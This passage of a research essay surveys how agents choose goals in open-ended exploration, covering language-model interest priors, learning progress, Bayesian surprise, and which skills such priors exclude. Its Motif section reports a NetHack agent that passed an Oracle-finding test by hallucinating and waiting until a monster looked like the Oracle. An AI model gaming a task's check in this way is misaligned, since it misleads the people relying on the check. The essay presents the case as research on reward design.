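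The Go and Erdős cases suggest that people can recognise that something works long before they understand it. AlphaGo Zero's opponents could lose to its corner play without understanding it. Lean verified Astra's disproof of Erdős's first problem before mathematicians had digested it, and Bloom made sense of the argument only by restating it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points that he found more natural. Quanta Magazine reported that an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to that problem, and within days related techniques solved other important problems. These results should count as discoveries even during the hours or months before anyone understood them.

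The difficult case is one with no score, no proof checker and no observer who can learn from what the agent does. In an open-ended world, an agent might develop a strange routine, and nobody could say whether it was an important skill or a useless one. Calling the routine a discovery seems empty unless it later helps with something that somebody can check. This is a reason to let the agent keep odd skills for a while before anyone judges them, which is easier with a method that evaluates results than with one that evaluates task names.

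## The case for letting the learner's own progress or surprise choose

A human-interest prior and a grounded reward both depend on a signal from outside the agent. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer of the French research institute Inria, Cédric Colas and their collaborators favour an internal signal and argue that the agent should practise whatever it is currently getting better at. A survey by Colas, Oudeyer and others, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses "autotelic" for agents that generate both their own goals and their own learning signals.

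They argue that how much practice a task deserves depends on how fast the learner would improve at it, which an outside judge rarely knows. People can misjudge what a machine will find difficult. In one of OMNI's tests, for example, GPT-3 dismissed "gather wood" as a repeat, although the agent knew no English. The agent's own record of successes and failures contains the information GPT-3 lacked. The agent can't see its future progress either, so most methods use its recent progress as a substitute.

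In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) describe the behaviour this should produce. A successful agent ignores the parts of the world that are random or out of its reach, and uses the skills it already has to learn new ones.

This view leaves room for human-interest priors. Colas himself argued in the LMA3 paper that agents need human culture as a source of goals. An agent can then use its learning progress to choose which of those goals to practise next. The disagreement is over how well learning progress can guide exploration without a separate judgement of which goals matter.

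### Whether people follow their own progress

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people use this strategy. In an online game, 382 players met four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods each monster liked, and learned at once whether they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In another, they also differed in a second feature that had no effect on the food. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on two features together. The last family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them.

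After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players had 250 rounds to spend as they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end, and gave the other 186 no goal. They then modelled the appeal of each family $i$ to a player as

$$U_i = w_{PC}\, PC_i + w_{LP}\, LP_i$$

where $PC_i$ is the share of correct guesses over the player's last 15 rounds with that family and $LP_i$ is the change in that share from the earlier to the later part of those rounds. A player with a negative $w_{PC}$ seeks out families they get wrong, and one with a positive $w_{LP}$ seeks out families they are getting better at.

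For over 70% of players, the model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone, even after a penalty for the extra term. Ten and colleagues then compared players whose choices mostly followed progress with players who mostly chose families where they made errors. After about 80 rounds, the error-seekers shifted toward the random family, where players never stop making errors. By the end, 64% of the progress-followers had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the error-seekers.

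The comparison doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results, because the researchers grouped the players afterwards, based on the choices they had made. The average weight on progress was also small, about 0.07 on a normalised scale with a standard deviation of about 0.63, so many players must have given progress no weight or a negative one. People seem to be sensitive to their own progress, but it is one influence among several.

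The outside goal had mixed effects. Of the players preparing for a test, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of those without a goal. But the players with the goal also spent 37% of their rounds on the random family, and some never gave up on it.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), people moved freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. They stayed longer where they were making more progress, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found both influences in 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen hiding game.

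Some researchers disagree about the right formula for learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a version without the absolute value, which Poli and colleagues promoted in a review, may be suboptimal.

None of these experiments tests how people weigh progress against importance. Players in the main study divided their time among tasks about what cartoon monsters eat, all equally unimportant. Learning progress should work best in that situation.

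### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

Measuring learning progress takes little compute for 107 Minecraft items but a great deal for tens of thousands of goals written in ordinary language. The most accurate method stops training at intervals and tests the agent on every goal. With 25,000 goals, even one attempt at each takes 25,000 episodes per check. Another method needs fewer episodes because it updates its estimate for a goal only when the agent practises that goal, but it misses improvement that comes from practising other goals. Researchers have often solved this by sorting goals into groups by hand and measuring progress per group, which relies on the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

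Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, have the agent predict its own competence instead. The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, that acts in a text game and learns from its successes. A second, separately trained copy of the same model reads a goal $g$ and outputs $C_\theta(g)$, the probability that the agent would achieve it. This copy trains on the goals and outcomes of recent episodes. MAGELLAN also stores older versions of the predictor's weights, so it can estimate learning progress without running any extra tests:

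$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = \lvert C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g) \rvert$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current weights and $\theta_{t-N}$ is the weights from $N$ updates earlier. Suppose the current predictor gives the agent a 30% chance of growing a cow and the older one gave it 10%. The estimated progress is then 0.20. For picking up a chair, the predictions are 98% and 97%, so the progress is 0.01. For an impossible goal, both predictions are 0, so the progress is also 0. MAGELLAN samples goals in proportion to these values, so it picks the cow 20 times as often as the chair. It also picks some goals at random, all of them at first and 20% later, in case progress has begun on a goal where it wasn't expected.

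The predictor's main advantage is that it generalises. A language model represents similar sentences in similar ways, so a success at growing one cow also raises the prediction for growing another in a different room. These similarities come partly from human text, but the model also had to learn to represent goals according to what the agent could and couldn't do. When Gaven and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the small network on top of it, the results were poor.

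They tested this in Little-Zoo, a text world they built for the purpose, where an agent uses water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with a set of objects in the scene. Most combinations are impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene with no water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores, and 0.1% (about 25 goals) growing carnivores.

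Each agent trained for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. An agent that picked goals uniformly at random would try each goal about 20 times and would make only about 500 attempts at growing carnivores. Gaven and colleagues compared random selection with MAGELLAN, with a method that tracked progress separately for each goal, and with one that tracked progress for groups of goals defined by an expert. Of the methods that did not use expert-defined groups, only MAGELLAN produced agents that reached 90% success in every category.

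The expert groups worked even faster. One of them contained all the impossible goals, so the agent could dismiss 20,000 goals at once, while MAGELLAN had to discover which ones were impossible. A prior provides this knowledge of what isn't worth trying, and in this experiment a hand-made prior was still the best.

The predictor also had to estimate success rates on goals the agent had never practised. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual rates on these goals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

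| Unseen goals | MAGELLAN | Separate record per goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

When each goal has a separate record, a new goal has no entry, and its success rate is assumed to be 0. That estimate looks perfect for carnivore goals only because agents trained this way never learned to grow carnivores. In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones during training. When an agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent continued about as well as with the expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no progress to apply to the new goals, and agents using the expert groups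 found the next learnable goals sooner.

Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled test to open-ended learning in the real world. Their test, Little-Zoo, also suits their method. Its main difficulty is telling possible goals from impossible ones, which learning progress does well, and its final score counts every category of possible goal equally. It has no learnable goals that aren't worth learning. Crafter with OMNI's numerical repeats has many, and agents that followed learning progress alone fell behind there.

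### Surprise as a measure of discovery

A scientific hypothesis has no success rate that could rise with practice, so learning progress doesn't apply to it directly. The nearest equivalent is a change in belief. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that receives a dataset but no research question, and searches for results that change a language model's beliefs. They rejected OMNI's approach of asking a language model what is interesting, because scientists disagree so much about this that an automatic imitation of their judgement is likely to be unreliable.

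Their measure is Bayesian surprise, the distance between what an observer believed before seeing the evidence and what it believes afterwards. The observer here is GPT-4o. The system asks it $n = 30$ times whether a hypothesis $H$ is true and counts the "true" answers, $k_{\text{prior}}$. It then runs an analysis of the data, shows GPT-4o the results, asks 30 more times, and counts again to get $k_{\text{post}}$. The counts define two Beta distributions, which describe how likely each value of a probability is:

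$$P_{\text{before}} = \text{Beta}(1 + k_{\text{prior}},\; 1 + n - k_{\text{prior}})$$

$$P_{\text{after}} = \text{Beta}(1 + k_{\text{prior}} + k_{\text{post}},\; 1 + 2n - k_{\text{prior}} - k_{\text{post}})$$

$$BS = D_{KL}(P_{\text{after}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{before}})$$

The mean of $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ is $a/(a+b)$. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

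Suppose GPT-4o answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the analysis. The first distribution is Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78. If it answers "true" only 3 times out of 30 after seeing the results, the second is Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45, and the divergence is about 7.6. If it answers "true" all 30 times, the second is Beta(55, 7), with a mean of 0.89, and the divergence is about 1.5. AutoDiscovery also requires the mean to cross 0.5, so only the first case counts as a surprise. The other case scores 0 because the model only became more confident in what it already believed.

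The two counts must be combined explicitly because GPT-4o's answers stop reflecting its prior belief once it is given evidence. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, for which its prior belief had a mean of 0.96. After they gave it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its direct answers fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior, while combining the counts by formula gave 0.74.

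The search for surprises builds a tree. Each node is a hypothesis the system has already tested, and GPT-4o proposes new ones after reading the chain of experiments that led to that node. Other copies of the model write the analysis in Python, check the output and fix errors. To decide which branch to extend, the system uses a relative of the rule that guided AlphaGo:

$$\frac{\text{surprises found from } H \text{ onward}}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \log N(\text{parent of } H)}{N(H)}}$$

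where $N$ counts visits and $C$ sets how much the search favours neglected branches. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the search has rarely visited. Each node can have only a few follow-ups at first, and the limit rises as the search returns to it, so that no branch grows too wide too early.

With 500 tests on each of 21 datasets from biology, economics and other fields, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler search strategies. In a February 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the change in the mean (0.33 in the first case above), which was easier to interpret and worked well enough. They also began giving larger rewards for larger changes, because the hard cut-off at 0.5 had discarded useful information about near misses.

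To see whether people were surprised too, they compared four versions of the search. One used Bayesian surprise as its reward, and the other three asked the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field then rated 1,620 hypotheses on sliders, with three people rating each hypothesis.

| Reward used in the search | Share surprising to people | Average interest (0–1) | Average usefulness (0–1) |
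|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| "Is it surprising?" | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| "Is it interesting?" | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| "Is it useful?" | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The 67% is impressive, but Agarwal and colleagues are generous in calling the raters "experts". They recruited these people through the survey platform Prolific, and the median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Among the raters most familiar with the subject, the share was 62%. As one would expect, a search for surprises also finds more of them than searches for something else.

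The interest and usefulness columns matter more for the argument about human-interest priors. People found the hypotheses from the search guided by the language model's judgment of interest no more interesting than those from the search guided by surprise. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest is too vague to serve as a reward. The raters may instead have given almost everything a high score, in which case the study can't show which search found the more interesting hypotheses. Either way, these raters detected no loss when surprise replaced interest.

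However, AutoDiscovery depends more on human interest than its reward suggests. GPT-4o learned its beliefs from human text, so a result is surprising when it contradicts what human writing would suggest. The component that plans the experiments is also prompted for a "creative and interesting new experiment", and most of the datasets come from published research. A hypothesis that GPT-4o never proposes has no chance of surprising it, like a move with a prior of exactly 0 in AlphaGo's search. Human text therefore still determines what the system looks at and what it expects to find, and the data determine only whether the expectation was right.

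Surprise also rewards bad guesses. More of the surprises came from data contradicting hypotheses the model believed than from data supporting hypotheses it doubted. Some of these contradictions must be real discoveries, but others may only refute plausible-sounding ideas that someone who knew the data well would never have believed. Running 500 analyses on one dataset will also turn up some patterns by chance. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that what surprises a language model is only a proxy for what is new to people, and suggest including the scientific literature when calculating surprise.

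### Testing what the agent doesn't understand

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, the player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. Common sense helps less here than in Crafter, because knowledge such as how to make a pickaxe doesn't apply. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that plays these games with Claude Opus 4.8. The system writes a Python program that simulates the game, keeps notes in plain English on unconfirmed ideas, and revises the program whenever the game does something the program didn't predict.

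A further component keeps track of uncertainty. For each type of object, action and situation, it counts what happened. The games are deterministic, so if clicking a square sometimes changes its colour and sometimes doesn't, the agent must be overlooking something, such as the colour of a neighbouring square. The component looks for a feature that separates the two outcomes, divides the cases accordingly, and gives each resulting group a priority for further testing:

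$$1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common outcome}}{1 + \text{number of observations}}$$

If the agent has tried something once, the priority is 0.5. If it has tried it eight times with the same result, the priority is about 0.11. If the eight tries split evenly between two results, it is about 0.56. The agent sees these numbers and decides which experiments to run.

On the 25 public games, the full system scored 78.4% on a measure that compares how many actions the agent and people needed. Without the uncertainty component, it scored 58.2% and finished 12 games instead of 20. Claude alone scored 1.5%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the system, above all the written simulation. The uncertainty component helped when the agent was stuck. In two of the games, the version without it kept repeating similar sequences of actions instead of testing other interactions. In others,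 it never properly learned how a button or projectile worked, so it could not finish a level that depended on that mechanic.

This is some of the best evidence against relying on a language model's own sense of what to try. Both versions used the same model, with the same common sense, but the one without the counts kept returning to familiar actions. Exploring at random did not fix this, and it often hurt performance once the agent already knew enough to win.

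But in some games, the extra exploration was wasted on uncertainties that had nothing to do with the goal. Courtis and colleagues note that an agent often can't know this in advance. With a human-interest prior, the agent guesses which uncertainties matter, assuming, for example, that keys and doors matter more than the pattern on the wallpaper. In a game designed to be unfamiliar, that guess may be wrong, and then the agent never tests the wallpaper.

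### The endless supply of learnable trivia

The strongest objection to progress and surprise, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with silverware, is that an agent can make real progress forever on things that nobody has a reason to learn. AutoDiscovery ran into a version of this problem. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), its developers found that many of its surprises were consequences of its earlier discoveries. The system had the model judge each hypothesis without taking earlier experiments into account, so the same basic finding could count as a surprise repeatedly in slightly different forms.

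When the researchers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief, the average number of surprises in a run of 200 tests fell from about 85 to 53. Over half of the original surprises disappeared, but some new ones appeared. Specialists who reviewed smaller samples judged that earlier findings were already relevant to 30% of the surprises in neuroscience and 25% of those in social science.

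A search rewarded for surprises that survived the correction found no more of them than the original search did. The search improved when Agarwal and colleagues also changed which hypotheses it tested. They removed near-duplicates, skipped candidates whose credibility earlier findings had already shifted a lot, and preferred candidates unlike anything tested before. Together these changes increased the number of lasting surprises by about 31%. The researchers warn that the credibility filter might also suppress hypotheses that deserve a second look because the evidence conflicts.

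The best answer to the silverware problem applies the same idea to skills. An agent with a separate record for every arrangement of forks measures progress each time it learns a new one. An agent that predicts its competence as MAGELLAN does will, after fifty arrangements, predict success at the fifty-first before trying it. Its older and newer predictions are then both close to 100%, so its estimated progress is close to 0 and it moves on, without anyone having labeled silverware uninteresting. It could also recover from GPT-3's mistake with "gather wood". It might at first predict success because the phrase resembles "collect wood", but a few failures during its random practice would correct the prediction.

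This answer works well for trivia that follow a pattern, which probably includes most of the examples in this debate, though nobody seems to have tried the obvious experiment of testing it on OMNI's boring tasks. The answer doesn't work for trivia without a pattern. An agent could memorise a phone book one entry at a time, and since no entry helps with the next, it would keep making progress until the book ran out. The filters in AutoDiscovery have the same problem, because they remove findings that follow from earlier ones but keep any number of unrelated findings that don't matter.

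Defenders of learning progress can reply, as Stanley and Lehman do with their idea of stepping stones, that nobody knows beforehand which unrelated facts will matter. Whether an agent can explore well on that assumption depends on how much of what it could learn is useful. In Pappalardo and colleagues' Craftax experiments, a language model's advice made little difference in the end when every goal counted equally, but a large difference when only one goal counted.

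## Which goals and skills such priors exclude

A human-interest prior can exclude a goal before the agent has tried it, whereas learning progress never excludes a goal permanently, because the agent returns to a goal once it starts to improve at it. The language model may never name the goal, or may label it boring or senseless, or no caption may be able to describe what reaching it looks like. Some of these exclusions prevent the agent from learning a skill, while others have almost no effect because the agent picks up the skill while practising something else.

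### The pickaxe that Codex never suggested

Du and colleagues found that, in Crafter, Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe. It did suggest making a diamond, although diamonds in the game have to be mined. The agent could make a pickaxe whenever it had wood and was near a table, since "make wood pickaxe" was one of its 260 actions, but it earned no reward for doing so.

ELLM never rewarded making a wood pickaxe, and 11 of Crafter's 22 achievements are either that goal or depend on it. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect coal and stone, and it needs stone to place a stone, build a furnace, or make a stone pickaxe or a stone sword. Iron requires the stone pickaxe, the two iron tools require iron and a furnace, and a diamond requires the iron pickaxe. The other 11 achievements are collecting wood, water and saplings, placing a table and a plant, making a wood sword, eating a cow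 and a grown plant, defeating a zombie and a skeleton, and waking up after sleep.

An agent could still make the pickaxe by accident, but rarely. The share of actions that ELLM's agents choose at random falls to 1% during training. At that rate, an agent would randomly choose "make wood pickaxe" about once every 26,000 steps, or fewer than 200 times in a run of 5 million. Most of those attempts would fail for lack of wood or a table, and the agent would have no reason to repeat a successful one.

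ELLM's reward rule made the problem worse because it also rewarded attempts to mine stone without a pickaxe. An agent rewarded only for successfully mining stone would normally discover that it needs one.

Even so, omitting the pickaxe goal probably made little difference in this experiment. ELLM's agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode, well short of the 11 they could reach without a pickaxe, and the oracle, which did reward the pickaxe, unlocked only about 9. The novelty methods did no better than ELLM when the later task was mining stone. The missing goal would have limited a stronger agent or a longer run.

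There is only indirect evidence on whether newer models also leave out the wood pickaxe. Du and colleagues report that suggestions improved considerably with the size of the model. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), an agent receives hints from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 every ten steps. The agent did especially well at making stone tools and collecting iron, which require making a wood pickaxe first, and it did better with GPT-4's hints than with GPT-3.5's. But a capable agent can learn to make a pickaxe without a hint. Qi and colleagues obtained diamonds, but their prompt listed every achievement, so their result doesn't settle the question either.

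Nobody seems to have given ELLM's original prompt to a current model and counted its errors. A current model would probably not miss the wood pickaxe, because people have written so much about Minecraft. But Du and colleagues attribute such errors to gaps in the model's knowledge of the domain, and those gaps are most likely in environments that few people have described.

### A thousandth of the practice

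OMNI doesn't remove boring tasks completely, since it multiplies their sampling weights by 0.001. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that all 105 learnable Crafter tasks show equal learning progress and that the 1,023 impossible ones, which never show any, get no practice. Before the language model steps in, the boring tasks' share of practice is

$$\frac{90}{15 + 90} = 85.7\%$$

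and afterwards it is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.001}{15 + 90 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.09}{15.09} = 0.6\%$$

A single boring task now comes up once in about 15,000 episodes. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 million steps with at most 1,500 steps per episode, so if every episode ran to the limit, each boring task would come up four or five times in the whole run. The actual frequencies differ because progress varies between tasks and over time, but a thousandth of the usual practice is almost no help in learning a task from scratch.

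OMNI's agents nevertheless learned more of the boring tasks than agents that followed learning progress alone, most likely because the harder tasks required the same repetition. The label "boring" was right in the sense that the agents didn't need to practise these tasks separately.

OMNI's exclusions clearly reduced what its agents learned in only one case, the test with synonyms. Zhang and colleagues gave each verb five alternatives, such as "gather", "harvest", "procure", "acquire" and "amass" for "collect". With six wordings each, the 15 interesting tasks became 90 and the 90 numerical repeats became 540. GPT-3 labelled the rewordings boring, and OMNI's agents learned 82 fewer tasks than the oracle's.

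On the 90 plain tasks, agents trained with OMNI and with the oracle both learned 66, equivalent to eleven tasks in all six wordings. OMNI's agents had a somewhat lower average success rate on the plain tasks (56% against 62%), but nearly all of their shortfall was in the repeat tasks, such as "harvest 7 coal". The likely reason is that the agent receives a task as an unordered collection of words. "Gather wood" and "collect wood" share a word, so some of the skill carries over, but a new verb combined with a number requires more than the agent had practised.

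Judging a task boring therefore does harm when the judge assumes a connection that the agent hasn't learned, but not when the agent can already do the task by other means. Here, one sentence in the prompt fixed the problem because the researchers knew what the agent was missing, which will often be harder to find out. For example, a person considers opening a door with the left hand the same skill as opening it with the right, but a robot may have to learn the two separately.

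### Goals that no caption can describe

A goal can disappear in either of ELLM's captions, the one that describes the scene or the one that describes the agent's action.

In Crafter, the first caption lists the kinds of object in view but not their number or position, so a single tree and a forest get the same caption. Du and colleagues included a task of planting two saplings in a row, and they note that even a highly skilled ELLM agent could not have learned it in advance, because the captioner cannot describe a row. The language model might have suggested planting a garden, but the method could not have detected whether the agent had done so.

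With the second kind of caption, produced by a captioner trained on people's descriptions, cutting grass never earned its reward. Chopping a tree often earned that reward instead, presumably because the phrases for both actions contain "chop". The agent would therefore learn to chop trees even if the language model repeatedly suggested cutting grass.

Du and colleagues' point that ELLM helps little with fine manipulation is plausible, but an agent can still learn a skill the language model never suggests if that skill leads to a goal the model does suggest. In Housekeep, the language model never suggested a step or a turn, but the robot learned to move because movement led to rewards for picking things up and putting them down.

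The prior is more likely to fail when a skill's useful intermediate stages also lack names. A robot hand learning to roll a pen between its fingers passes through many partial successes, such as a grip that holds a little longer than before. A language model could reward the finished trick, but the agent would first have to reach it without intermediate rewards, which is the sparse-reward problem ELLM was meant to solve.

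### Goals that look senseless

A language model can also reject a goal because it seems wrong. In Housekeep, the crowd's answers counted the living-room cabinet as a right place for a pan, but the model rejected it. Most people would probably reject it too. Du and colleagues attribute such cases to disagreement among the people who supplied the answers, but an agent rewarded according to those answers still misses a placement that counts as correct.

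One goal in Crafter, cutting grass, looks fairly pointless but is useful because it can produce a sapling that the agent can plant and later eat. To someone who doesn't know the game, it is no more obviously sensible than mining grass, which Du and colleagues count as violating common sense. Their main prompt listed "chop grass" among its seven example goals, so Codex didn't need to infer that it was useful. Their second prompt omitted it but told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft, where breaking grass yields seeds. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would have proposed an odd but useful goal without such help.

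The second prompt also told the model not to suggest undesirable things such as eating a skeleton, but 45% of its suggestions were still senseless or impossible. Tolerating some senseless suggestions can be useful, because a model that made fewer of them would also suggest fewer goals that only seem senseless. This makes no difference in Crafter, where "mine grass" has no effect, but it would in a world with less intuitive rules.

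*Mars* (2024) introduces a version of Crafter that changes where terrain appears, how survival works and what each achievement requires. For example, a table or furnace can need different materials than usual. Every task remains achievable and the supply of resources stays balanced, so an agent can succeed if it works out the new rules. Common sense about the game is misleading in *Mars*, and *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* found that misleading appearances slowed people down more than meaningless ones did.

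*WALL-E 2.0* (2025) uses Mars to test a language-model agent that checks each action against a model of how the environment works before taking it. ELLM has no such check, so if the language model kept recommending the ordinary recipe for a table, the agent would keep earning rewards for attempting it, whether or not a table appeared.

Neither Mars nor WALL-E 2.0 tests a human-interest prior in the sense used here, where a language model chooses goals for a reinforcement-learning agent to practise. Mars would be a good place to test one, although its rules defy common sense about how to achieve goals but leave the goals themselves ordinary. For example, the rules change how an agent places a table, but placing a table is still an achievement.

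Language models can also help when a task is wrongly judged impossible. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to handle delicate objects but has never managed to peel an egg. Its learning progress on peeling is zero, so a method based on success rates alone treats the task as hopeless. A language model given the agent's record might conclude that the agent only needs more attempts. They have preliminary results suggesting that GPT-4 can combine these considerations, but they did not train agents this way.

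### Ordinary goals, strange methods

A prior that favours ordinary goals doesn't necessarily produce ordinary behaviour. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play NetHack, a game in which the player descends through a dungeon that is different every time and contains hundreds of kinds of monster. The game displays a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." Motif turns these messages into a reward in three stages:

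1. The researchers collect messages from games played by an earlier agent, and a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters compares them in pairs. For each pair it picks the better message or neither.
2. A small network learns a score $r$ for each message so that the scores reproduce these choices.
3. A new agent trains on the scores, alone or together with the game's own reward.

In the second stage, the predicted probability that the language model prefers message $a$ to message $b$ is

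$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If opening a door scores 2 and bumping into a wall scores 0, the network predicts that the language model prefers the door 88% of the time. The agent's reward for a message $m$ is then

$$r^{i}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game and $\beta$ sets how quickly repeats lose value. The cut-off $\epsilon$ reduces noise from the language model's mistakes. It also excludes things, because an event that the model ranks low earns nothing, however useful it may turn out to be. And if a message never came up in the earlier games, the language model never judged it, so its reward depends on what the network infers from the letters.

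Agents trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than agents trained to maximise the score. They also killed more monsters, survived longer and were less likely to kill their own pet. In tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, Motif's agents made significant progress, while agents trained with RND or with only the game's reward never succeeded. On the easiest version, reaching the second level, Motif's agents learned faster but RND's final performance was better. This may be a small drawback of the prior, since an agent that is also rewarded for fighting and survival has less incentive to go straight to the stairs.

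One task rewards the agent for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deeper than the fifth level. No method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Agents trained on Motif's reward together with the task's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, yet they almost never left the first level. They stayed alive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which made them hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. They then approached a monster and waited, without attacking it, until it looked like the Oracle, which the environment counted as completing the task.

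Finding the Oracle is a sensible goal, and the events that the language model preferred were mostly sensible too, but hardly anyone would have suggested the agent's method. An agent trained only on the task's reward never found this method, so the ordinary skills that Motif encouraged, such as surviving and fighting, made it possible. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition: two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to unacceptable behaviour when combined.

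This partly answers the worry that human-interest priors suppress unusual skills. The priors restrict which results are rewarded, but the agent can reach a rewarded result by a route that nobody would have named. A preference for human goals therefore does not guarantee that an agent's behaviour will stay familiar. The trick was useful only for fooling the environment's test, so it is not an example of unusual competence, meaning a useful skill that few people would think to name.

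Small changes in the prompt's wording changed what the agents did. With a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning, they went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Adding a single preference to the prompt also changed what agents practised. A preference for gold doubled the gold they collected, and one for combat raised kills by 150%. It is therefore hard to say in general what a human-interest prior excludes, because that depends partly on the prompt.

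Hafner observed that agents trained on Crafter's reward built tunnels, bridges and houses, none of which is among the game's 22 achievements. These skills presumably helped the agents survive or reach things that did count. ELLM would do little to encourage building a house, because it rewards placing a stone only once per episode. OMNI's main experiments removed hunger and enemies, which eliminated most of the reasons to build a shelter.

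### Why the benchmarks hide the cost

Each score reported for ELLM and OMNI measures how much of a list written by people the agent completed, so building a house would not have raised any of them.

Let $U$ be all the useful skills in an environment, $K$ the skills on the benchmark's list, and $P$ the skills that the prior lets the agent learn. The benchmark measures the first of these two fractions, and the cost of the prior depends on the second:

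$$\frac{|P \cap K|}{|K|} \qquad\qquad \frac{|P \cap U|}{|U|}$$

Suppose an environment contains 100 useful skills, 22 of them on the benchmark's list, and a prior allows 20 of those 22 but only 10 of the other 78. The benchmark score is 91%, although the agent can learn only 30% of the useful skills. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The benchmark score will tend to be the higher of the two because the list is not a random sample of the useful skills. People choose the list by asking which skills are meaningful, and the language model has learned from people's writing to make the same kind of choice.

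Each of the main experiments also measures success only on a selected set of goals. Hafner chose Crafter's achievements as meaningful milestones, and Du and colleagues define a perfect exploration method as one that unlocks all of them in every episode. Crowdsourced judgments determined where Housekeep's objects belong. Zhang and colleagues took their 15 interesting tasks from Hafner's list and derived the boring ones from those. In their kitchen experiment, a task counted only if it had come up in training, so failing to learn a skill that no method had proposed did not lower any method's score.

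This is also why the wood pickaxe is a well-documented omission. Anyone can check Codex's suggestions against Hafner's list. If Codex had also failed to suggest something useful that Hafner left out, nobody would have noticed.

Limiting exploration to goals that people would list is reasonable for a finished product with known tasks. Someone who buys a household robot wants objects where most people would put them, and loses little if the robot lacks a skill that no customer would ask for. The limit is a problem for open-ended learning, which aims to find skills that nobody knew to ask for. It also excludes stepping stones, which people leave off their lists because their value isn't visible yet.

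For a fairer test, researchers could run agents with several different exploration methods in the same world, collect every skill that helped with some later task, and check how many of those skills an agent guided by a human-interest prior could perform. People would no longer choose the skills, though selecting the later tasks would still involve human judgement.

In the table below, "shown" means an experiment recorded the exclusion, "argued" means there is good reason to expect it, and "untested" means nobody seems to have measured it.

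| Excluded competence | Example | How the agent loses it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step the language model leaves out | The wood pickaxe and the ten achievements behind it | Codex never suggests it | Shown for Codex, untested for current models |
| A repeat that the agent can't connect to what it knows | Numerical repeats in new wording | GPT-3 labels it boring | Shown |
| A correct answer that looks wrong | A pan in the living-room cabinet | The language model rejects it | Shown |
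| An action that people describe by its result | Cutting grass | The learned captioner mentions only the sapling | Shown |
| An arrangement or a quantity | Two saplings in a row | The caption leaves out positions and numbers | Argued |
| A fine movement whose stages have no names | Rolling a pen between the fingers | No caption can reward partial success | Argued |
| A skill that depends on unusual rules | A table made from an unexpected material, as in *Mars* | The language model suggests the usual recipe | Untested |
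| Unusual competence as a goal in its own right | A useful routine without a name | Nobody proposes it and no benchmark lists it | Untested |

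## Whether language models share people's sense of what is interesting

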